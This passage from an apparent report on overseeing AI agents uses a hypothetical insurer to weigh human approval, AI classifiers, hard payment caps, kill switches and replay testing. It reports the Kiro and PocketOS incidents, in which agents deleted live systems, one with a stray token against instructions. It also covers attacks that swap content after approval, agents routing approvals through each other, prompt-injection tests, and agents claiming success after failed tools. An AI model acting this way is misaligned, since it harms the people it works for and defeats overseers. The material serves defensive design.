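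A third group in the same experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of what the assistant asked for, and the share of bad actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group without rules. The insurer should therefore be wary of rules that only postpone a decision. A rule such as "never pay an account that the customer added this week" makes the decision in advance.

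Reviewing plans appears more promising, because people reject 39% of them. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, whereas a single command may show only a technical step. But users may reject a plan because they want a different result rather than because they have spotted a danger, and Anthropic did not test this by planting bad plans.

The insurer might have a senior handler approve one rule for paying all windscreen claims after a hailstorm, instead of approving each claim separately. An hour on the rule and a sample of 50 claims would be better than a few seconds on each of 2,000 claims. A mistake in the rule would affect every claim, so the insurer would still need to cap the total payout.

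An approved plan also doesn't guarantee that later steps will follow it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from.

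Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens to test what reviewers need to see. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six prohibited actions.

| What the screen showed | Prohibited actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
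| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the analysis was not preregistered. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on layout alone. Its new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

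The insurer's screen should therefore show the photograph, the bill, the relevant policy clause, any earlier claims on the car, the exact sum to be paid and the receiving account. If the agent hasn't searched for earlier claims, the screen should show that too. With that information, handler H-31 could have noticed the missing search before paying for the same windscreen a second time.

### Judging first, planted errors and time

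A common suggestion is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's answer first and found no clear difference in overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI was generally good at these cases, so following it usually helped. The result might be different with an AI that was often wrong.

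The clinicians could also influence the AI. When it was given their answer first, its list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it answered independently. If the insurer wants two independent opinions, it should have the reviewer and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. In the radiography study, some people who had committed to a correct answer still abandoned it after seeing wrong feedback.

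Hiding the AI's answer is still a good way to measure its effect. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection trial in which social workers saw an algorithm's risk score for a randomly assigned group of households but not for a second group. They followed nearly identical procedures for both. The insurer could hide the recommendation for a random 5% of the claims that go to handlers, or 125 a day, and compare the results with the rest.

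The insurer can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It could add 400 wrong recommendations to the queue over a month and set the payment system to reject them. If handlers stopped 360, their catch rate would be 90%, give or take about three percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, or the figure will be a poor guide to how many errors handlers catch in ordinary work. The insurer should tell handlers that it runs such tests, and let them know promptly when they miss a planted error.

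Planted errors might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an annual test would do little to keep people alert from day to day.

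Careful checking takes time. In that study, participants who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the screens that led to better decisions roughly doubled the time taken. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 2,500 claims need 417 hours, or 52 handlers working eight hours each without a break. With 26 handlers, each check would have to be cut to five minutes, or half the claims would have to wait.

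Handlers must also be able to refuse without being punished for slowing the queue. None of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority or targets, so they cannot show how much this matters. But the insurer can avoid obvious pressure by not setting a quota for approvals and by letting handlers refer a claim to a colleague without losing their bonus.

### Automatic screening with people for the remainder

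Screening can reduce the number of harmless cases that people have to read. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 83% of those and 0.4% of the rest. It will block about 48 actions, eight of them dangerous. A reviewer of the blocked actions will find danger in one case out of six, compared with one in a thousand without screening. Nobody will see the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed unless the insurer also checks a random sample.

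How much people have to review depends on how well the screen picks out the bad cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

Other AI models can also direct a reviewer's attention without making the decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The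 trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

### Whether a second AI can replace the human approver

Anthropic's study supports replacing human reviewers with the classifier, which caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers and was not subject to fatigue. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, the flagged sessions were not a random sample, and an AI model graded the harm.

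In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to trick an agent. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without the classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a harmful package that looks like a routine part of a project.

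Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports weaker results for an earlier version of the classifier. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

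Consent is also the main difficulty in Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three products deliberately incomplete requests, such as one to delete old files without specifying whose. The AI approvers let through 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, and using stronger models did not reliably help.

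In 132 of 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read included the rules that made the action out of scope. When Yang and colleagues added the rules, the approvers' miss rates for the same recorded actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the approvers blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

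An approver can catch 89% of dangerous commands, such as one to wipe a disk, and still miss most unauthorised ones, because many look routine. A command to delete a colleague's files looks like any other deletion. The person who made the request has an advantage over a second AI because they know whose files they meant. A reviewer who receives the request from someone else lacks that advantage.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for much of his work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent is changing live infrastructure.

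The insurer could reasonably let a second AI approve small payments if the payment rules are written down and someone checks a random sample. The second AI could confirm, for example, that the bill matches the photograph and that the agent has searched for earlier claims. For refusals and accusations of fraud, a second AI would not provide the human intervention that Article 22 can require. Those cases should go to handlers with enough time and evidence to disagree, so the insurer should also keep their queue short.

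## Limits that hold when the AI or the reviewer is wrong

Human reviewers and a second AI both miss some bad decisions, but a hard limit outside the model does not depend on either. If the insurer's payment service rejects every request above $500 from the agent's login, a $5,000 request fails whether the model misread the bill or a fraudster hid instructions in the claim. Larger payments need a login that only handlers hold, and that login can have its own limit.

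### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The insurer could instead write "never pay more than $500 without approval" into the prompt. This is quick and easy, but the rule then depends on the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to limit.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested an instruction of this kind on Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompt told each model to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then ruled on 150 cases, five times each, and let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

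That figure counts a request for approval as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. If a person answered these requests, the result would be better but probably still not good. GPT-6 Astra treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and answered "execute" in 67.3% of all its calls. Only a fifth of the cases were harmless, so it answered "execute" in at least 59% of calls about the rest. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek also made the opposite error, asking for confirmation in 28% and 63% of calls about harmless work. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

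Jing cites a 2026 OWASP standard that requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to decide what an agent may access. The prompt can still state the $500 ceiling so that the agent wastes less time on requests the payment service will reject.

### What hard limits bound

| What the limit bounds | Example at the insurer | Where the check runs | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
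| Access | The agent can request payments but cannot change a customer's account details | Login and permission system | Misuse of the permissions it has |
| Size | $500 per claim and $3 million a day | Payment service | Many wrong payments below the caps |
| Speed | 20 payments a minute | Gateway in front of the payment service | Slow, steady errors |
| Reversibility | Larger payments wait an hour; deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | Payment queue and storage system | Errors that nobody notices in time |
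| Continuation | Automatic decisions stop after 45 refusals in an hour | Separate monitoring program | Errors that don't change the number of refusals |

The agent must be able to call these programs but not change them. If its login can edit the payment service's settings, the agent can raise the $500 cap itself.

### Access and the Kiro incident

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The windscreen agent needs to read motor policies and request payments to accounts already on file, so it doesn't need access to life insurance records. Short-lived credentials also limit how long access lasts. If a login expires after 15 minutes, someone who finds it in a file the following week can't use it.

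People can also use the agent to do things they aren't authorized to do themselves, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. If a trainee may approve payments only up to $200 but can instruct an agent that may pay up to $500, the trainee can in effect pay $500. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends checking every tool call against both the requester's permissions and the agent's.

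An agent can inherit too much access, as happened with Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. This interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, for 13 hours.

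Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error. It said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one region.

The two accounts are compatible. An engineer with excessive permissions may go years without deleting an environment because the job seldom calls for it, but an agent with the same login may delete one within minutes if that looks like the quickest fix.

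Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company also required a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed the report's emphasis on AI. Both rules add a human approver, who may miss the problem. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro even if every approver had agreed to the change.

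### Reversibility and the PocketOS incident

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Press reports disagree about which credential the agent used. According to an account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete data.

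The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. The most recent backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. According to Crane, the agent had instructions not to take destructive actions unless asked. Railway later recovered the data.

A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion. Soft deletion, which hides data at first and erases it only after, say, 30 days, would have made it harmless. A separate backup would also have helped if it needed a different login. With the same login, an agent that can delete the original can also delete the backup.

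Payments are harder to reverse than deletions, so the insurer has to add its delay before it sends the money. Holding larger payments for an hour helps only if a person or program checks them during that time; otherwise, the hold just delays a wrong payment. A program could search for earlier claims on the same car and text the customer if the receiving account is new.

### Caps on size and speed

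With 10,000 claims a day, a cap of $500 per claim still allows $5 million in daily payments. The insurer makes 9,180 payments on an ordinary day, which would total about $2.3 million if the average is $250. A daily cap of $3 million on total payments would leave room for a busy day and reduce the maximum loss, though the agent could still make about $700,000 in wrong payments on top of the genuine ones.

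Narrower caps stop some errors much earlier. If the payment service accepts only one payment per claim number, an agent that tries to pay the same claim four thousand times will succeed only once. The duplicate windscreen payment in March had a new claim number, so this rule would have allowed it. A limit of one windscreen payment per car every six months would have blocked it, even though handler H-31 had approved it.

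A rate limit gives people time to react. The most the insurer can lose before someone stops the agent is

payments per minute × cap per payment × minutes until the stop.

With limits of 20 payments a minute and $500 per payment, a faulty agent could pay out at most $150,000 in 15 minutes. Without the rate limit, software that sends 50 payments a second could reach the $3 million daily cap in two minutes.

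Caps also delay valid claims. After a hailstorm, the insurer might reach the $3 million cap by early afternoon, and the remaining customers would have to wait. Somebody outside the claims team should have the authority to raise the cap for a day, and the audit trail should record this as a risk waiver with a reason and an end time. If staff raise the cap every week, it is too low or the insurer has stopped taking it seriously.

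### Circuit breakers

Money caps don't limit wrong refusals, because a refusal pays out nothing. A circuit breaker can, by halting automatic decisions when a monitored quantity crosses a set value. The insurer normally refuses 610 of 10,000 claims a day, or about 25 an hour if claims arrive evenly. A breaker set to trip at 45 refusals an hour would seldom trip by chance. If the model misread a clause that applied to 5% of claims and refused them all, refusals would rise to about 45 an hour. The breaker would have a roughly even chance of tripping in any hour and would probably trip within three hours.

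A lower setting would trip the breaker sooner but cause more false alarms. The breaker would also miss an error that replaced correct refusals with wrong ones, since the total number of refusals would stay the same. It should count decisions in a log that the agent cannot write to.

### Knight Capital and the rule for stockbrokers

Securities trading is a mature precedent for such limits, because trading software has long been able to lose large sums faster than people can react. Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

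A technician at Knight had failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and that server still contained the function. The function split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. But years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the server kept sending orders. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

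No AI was involved, but several of Knight's safeguards failed in ways that an insurer could repeat:

- Knight checked orders before they entered the routing software, but did not compare the orders coming out with those that had gone in.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion.
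- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- Staff had no adequate written plan for such an incident. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, already required brokers to prevent this kind of loss. Its main controls have close equivalents at the insurer:

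| What the rule requires of a broker | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit in total | Daily cap of $3 million |
| Block orders that exceed set price or size limits, individually or over a short period | $500 cap and rate limit |
| Block orders that appear to be duplicates | One payment per claim number |
| Restrict trading systems to authorised people and accounts | Separate, short-lived login for the agent |
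| Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | No access to the caps for the AI provider or the agent |

The financial checks must run before an order reaches the market. The rule also requires a yearly review of the controls and a certification by the chief executive. Knight was subject to the rule in 2012 and paid a $12 million penalty for violating it, so the legal duty to have limits did not ensure that they worked.

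Another weakness of the comparison with insurance is that an insurer may not learn about a wrong refusal for months, whereas a broker can calculate its exposure second by second. Caps modelled on trading rules work best for payments and other actions that are easy to count.

### An experiment in separating duties

Companies have long prevented fraud by not letting the employee who requests a payment also approve it. Jing built a version of this for AI agents and measured its effects. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate with 17 fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the record afterwards. The gate, its rules and the record are outside the agent's reach.

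The 313 test cases included 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised ones, such as a deletion that hid the file's location behind an abbreviation. The rest tested tampering after approval and deliberately introduced faults, such as a missing rules file. Jing assumed that the agent was the attacker or that someone had taken control of it. As in the prompt test, a request for human approval counted as permission.

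| Set-up | Disguised attacks that got through | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules check the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full separation plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which confines the agent's changes to one working folder, caused all of the last improvement and all of the lost usefulness. The gate approved work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent change, so some harmless tasks passed the gate but failed in the sandbox. Making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders should recover some of those tasks. Even in the last set-up, 23% of openly dangerous operations still passed or went to a person for approval.

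The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those did damage, a rate of 7.6%. The model had also predicted damage in five cases, but not the same five, so the close match is partly luck. In one of the attacks that did damage, the agent deleted a file on a different drive, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deleting. The sandbox gave no warning.

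A more direct comparison used the same attacks with and without the sandbox. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the attack succeeded only when the sandbox was off, and in no pair did it succeed only when the sandbox was on. This is good evidence that the sandbox helps, although the tests covered one Windows computer and did not include agents working together to evade the rules.

Two of the four defects that Jing found would matter to any insurer. In an early version, an agent could get approval for one file and then swap in another. At the insurer, a handler could approve $340 for a garage and the agent could then change the account number. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to a hash of the exact content and checking the hash again just before the action. The fix raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. The other defect let an agent use the same approval twice, which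 at the insurer would mean paying the garage again, so each approval now works only once.

A design review had missed both defects. Jing found them by running attacks that actually deleted a decoy file or reused an old approval. Another defect made the system refuse legitimate requests, which looked like extra caution. In tests that deliberately broke part of the system, it stopped safely only 87.5% of the time.

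The experiment also tested the ledger, the file in which the system records its decisions. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.7% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.3% did. A lock that let only one program write at a time prevented these losses but made each entry take about 4.5 times as long.

Searches of the ledger slowed as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards cut the time to under a millisecond for the newest record, but only to 228 milliseconds for the oldest. At four entries per claim, the insurer would reach 50,000 lines in 30 hours and more than a million in a month. It should therefore use an indexed database for any record that a payment has to wait for.

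### Singapore's framework for financial agents

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that applies such checks before every action a financial AI agent takes. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, eight companies helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. Fintech News Singapore lists settling insurance claims among the actions the framework is meant for.

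The agent first submits what SAFR calls a governance envelope, a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that then handle it. For the insurer they would work like this:

1. **Agent identity** checks that the request comes from the registered windscreen agent.
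2. **The controls repository** supplies the rules for this payment, such as the $500 cap and any limits that the customer has set.
3. **The disposition engine** compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the payment, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe".
4. **The audit log** adds the decision to a tamper-evident record.

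The white paper bases the choice of outcome on five factors, which Boksic (2026) lists in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. An accusation of fraud over a $200 claim would score low on financial materiality but high on the effect on the customer, so the insurer could escalate it while paying a routine $450 claim automatically. The white paper also criticises how companies currently escalate cases, through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline and no audit record.

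The envelope's weakness is that the agent supplies the evidence the system uses to judge it. According to Boksic, the white paper itself warns that an attacker could make an agent submit a false but consistent account of its steps. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's tool calls. His employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the advice agrees with what Dai and colleagues found when they tested falsified logs.

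A firm can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The gateway is safer for the insurer if it is the only route to the payment service, because the check then runs even if the agent doesn't request it.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Firms choose their own thresholds, so two insurers could both follow SAFR with very different caps.

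SAFR mainly concerns a firm's checks on agents' actions, but customers are starting to use their own agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, reports that MAS will help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a financial institution check whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent may do. Some people give their agents their bank login. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this because there is too little assurance that it is safe.

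### Limits across a chain of agents

Limits on single actions can fail when several actions add up. An agent that may pay up to $500 at a time could settle a $1,350 repair as three payments of $450, each of which passes. *Agentic Accountability* sorts actions into four tiers, from full automation to prohibition, and calls this kind of splitting "tier laundering". It proposes checking whether several low-tier actions together amount to a higher-tier one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on combined actions among the field's main unsolved problems.

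A shared counter solves the simplest cases within one company. The payment service could keep a running total for each car, whichever agent makes the request. It must reserve the money before it approves a payment. Otherwise, two agents could both read a total of $0 against a limit of $500 and each pay $450.

The counter doesn't help when the chain spans several companies. Suppose an insurer's agent authorises a repair company's agent to spend $400, and that agent asks two suppliers' agents for parts. Each supplier might believe that the full $400 is available. Authority should shrink as it passes along the chain, so that the two suppliers have $400 between them, but all the companies would need to share a record of what remains.

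Approval by another agent can fail in a similar way. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". If the insurer's payment agent is allowed to call the approval agent and also write that agent's instructions, it can in effect approve its own payments.

### Stopping safely

The insurer's stop switch must cancel the agent's login, hold payments already in the queue, and stop any scheduled tasks or other agents that the agent started. If it only closes the agent's window, a program that has copied a valid login may keep working. Short-lived credentials also help, because a copied login that expires after 15 minutes limits how long the program can continue.

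A company that has never used its stop switch doesn't know how long stopping takes. The insurer should rehearse at an inconvenient hour, with the staff who would be on duty then, and measure the time from the first alarm to the last payment. If stopping takes 40 minutes instead of the expected 15, the possible loss at 20 payments a minute rises from $150,000 to $400,000. Rehearsals should use a copy of the system. During one of Jing's tests, two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

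Stopping the agent halfway through a task can cause harm. If the switch cuts it off after it has cancelled a customer's old policy but before it has started the new one, the customer is left uninsured. The agent should therefore start the new policy first, so that an interruption leaves the customer with two policies rather than none. With payments, the agent may be stopped after the bank has sent the money but before the agent has recorded it. If every request carries a fixed claim number and the payment service accepts each number only once, staff can restart the agent without paying twice.

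The insurer may want two switches. One would stop the agent from taking new claims but let it finish those in progress, which suits a gradual rise in errors. The other would stop all its work immediately, for use when the agent is paying a fraudster, and staff would then have to check each unfinished claim by hand.

Even if the system stops cleanly, claims will build up while it is off. In three hours, 1,250 more would arrive, and handlers would need 208 hours to check them properly at ten minutes each. The insurer should decide in advance which claims to handle first and how long customers can wait. Otherwise, managers will be under pressure to switch the system back on before anyone has found the fault.

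## Testing on past cases and in simulation

In a replay test, the insurer runs its system on last year's claims to see what it would have decided. It can do this before letting the system decide live claims, or before switching it back on after a stop. The test is inexpensive, puts no customer at risk, and includes the blurred photographs and unreadable bills that real customers send. However, it is hard to know which decisions were right.

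### Past decisions as an answer key

Counting how often the system agrees with the handlers is the quickest way to score a replay, but it rewards the system for copying their mistakes. If handlers got 4% of last year's claims wrong, a system that copied every mistake would score 100% and a perfect system only 96%. The insurer should instead have experienced staff make a fresh decision on each claim where the system and the handler disagreed, without telling them which answer came from the system. The staff should also recheck some claims where the two agreed, because both can be wrong, as the agent and handler H-31 were about the windscreen in March.

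In some past cases, nobody ever learned the right answer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company knew whether borrowers had repaid the loans its officers approved, so it could check whether a stricter AI would have been right to refuse them. It had no repayment records for the loans its officers refused, so it couldn't check whether a more lenient AI would have been right to approve them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

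Suppose a new version of the insurer's system would pay 100 of the 610 claims that the insurer refuses on an ordinary day. These 100 claims are 1% of the day's total. Paying them would lower the error rate by one percentage point if all 100 are genuine and raise it by one point if all are false. That two-point range is wider than the 0.75% error rate that the insurer accepts from automatic payments and refusals.

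The insurer can check its past refusals more easily than the lender can, because it can reopen a refused claim and call the garage. It should not assume that refused claims resemble paid ones with the same data. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, the person who decided may have known something that isn't in the file. For example, a handler might have refused a claim because of a phone call that nobody wrote down.

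Human decisions also can't be rerun, because a handler who has seen the AI's advice cannot decide the same claim again as if they hadn't. D'Amour reviews a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that avoids this problem by randomly providing the AI's advice in some cases and withholding it in others. Even though the outcomes of refused cases are missing, the method can compare people with and without AI exactly, but it can give only a range when the comparison is with an AI deciding alone.

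### Judging a new policy from old decisions

An inverse-propensity estimate uses old decisions to predict the results of a new policy. It gives extra weight to outcomes of actions that the old policy seldom took. In the form given by *Double Clipping* (2023), the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *rᵢ* × *newᵢ* / *oldᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the outcome of past claim *i*, *oldᵢ* is the probability with which the old policy chose the action it took, and *newᵢ* is the probability that the new policy would choose the same action.

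Suppose the insurer is considering paying all windscreen claims automatically. Last year, it chose at random which ones to pay automatically and which to send to a handler, with different odds for small and large bills. Auditors later checked every automatic payment.

| Repair bill | Claims | Chance of automatic payment | Paid automatically | Wrong | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
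| Under $300 | 500 | 90% | 450 | 9 | 1/0.9 | 10 |
| $300 or more | 500 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 1/0.1 | 50 |

The weighted estimate is 60 errors in 1,000 claims, or 6%. At $200 per error, automation would cost $12 per claim, compared with $6 for a review. A simple count gives 14 errors in 500 automatic payments, or 2.8%, which would cost $5.60 per claim and make automation look worthwhile. This count understates the error rate because nine in ten of those payments were for small bills.

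The method fails if the old policy never took the action in question. The insurer now sends every claim below 97% confidence to a handler, so its log contains no automatic payments at 95% that could be weighted. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that the data then contain no information about what would have happened, and that the usual statistical fixes mostly change which cases are studied. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* (2023) describes the same problem in pricing, where companies' rules tend to involve little randomness.

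The insurer could collect the missing data by automatically deciding a random 2% of the claims between 94% and 97%, or 30 a day. On the invented day, automating such a claim costs $10 and reviewing it costs $7, so the experiment would add about $90 a day. *Double Clipping* explains that more randomness worsens service for some customers, while less randomness makes the estimate unstable. At 2%, each sampled claim represents 50 claims, so a single error counts as 50 in the estimate.

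Even in the table, one more error on a large bill would raise the estimate from 6% to 7%. Analysts often cap the weights to make the estimate more stable, but this biases it. A cap of five would lower the estimate to 3.5%. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) suggests checking for extreme weights and calculating the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Here it is 180, so the 500 automatic payments give an estimate about as precise as 180 equally weighted ones would.

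The estimate can also be wrong if people chose the past actions for reasons missing from the log, and no test of the data can rule this out. Having software choose actions at random avoids the problem, provided the log records the probability of each choice.

### Replays as forecasts

OpenAI uses a method called Deployment Simulation to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The new model writes replies in past conversations with users, and OpenAI counts the bad ones. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method was right 92% of the time about whether misbehavior would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

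*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* separately examines problems whose rate in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these problems, the replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in these replays as in live use, which matters because they may behave differently when they recognise one.

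OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks. Last year's claims may not include any repair bills with hidden instructions for the agent, so the insurer would have to write some. Old cases also go out of date. When OpenAI replayed about 100,000 publicly shared conversations, it cautioned that older public chats may not produce the same failures as current private ones.

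A replay becomes less useful once the system does something that wasn't done in the original case. If the new agent asks the customer for a second photograph, last year's file contains no reply, and the test cannot continue without a simulated customer.

### A copy of the office, with faults

To build a simulated environment, the insurer needs copies of its policy database and claims register, filled with invented customers, and a payment service that records requests without sending money. A program resets everything before each run. Another language model plays the customer from a short brief, such as "your windscreen cracked on Tuesday and you can't find your policy number".

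The score should depend on what the agent changed in the copy. An agent that writes "your claim has been paid" should pass only if the register shows one payment, for the right sum, to the right account.

The insurer can then damage the environment on purpose:

| Fault | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The policy has no start date | Send the claim to a handler |
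| Contradictory records | The photograph shows a windscreen and the bill is for a rear window | Ask the customer or the garage |
| Failing tool | The search for earlier claims times out | Try again, then send the claim to a handler |
| False success | The payment service reports success but records no payment | Check the register before telling the customer |

Silent faults such as the last one may deserve the most attention. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that changes one tool response and keeps the others the same, so that any difference in the agent's behaviour comes from the fault. Across five set-ups, the main weakness was bad data that looked normal, rather than crashes. Developers can also repeat the same fault to check whether a repair worked.

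He, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SSCBench* why a count of failures is not enough. They planted four kinds of false information in 1,191 runs of shop and airline tasks, including an update that a tool reported as successful but never made. The agent relied on the false information in 44 runs where evidence against it also appeared. In 27 of these, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information.

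If an agent tells a customer about a payment that never happened, the remedy depends on whether it checked the register first. If it had checked and seen that the register was unchanged, it ignored the evidence and may need a better model or prompt. If it hadn't checked, the insurer can make the check compulsory.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that asking an agent to reflect on its own work did not by itself make recovery reliable. It cites a similar result from *ReliabilityBench* (2026), in which a self-reflecting agent handled combined stresses worse than a simpler agent did.

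### What a clean test proves

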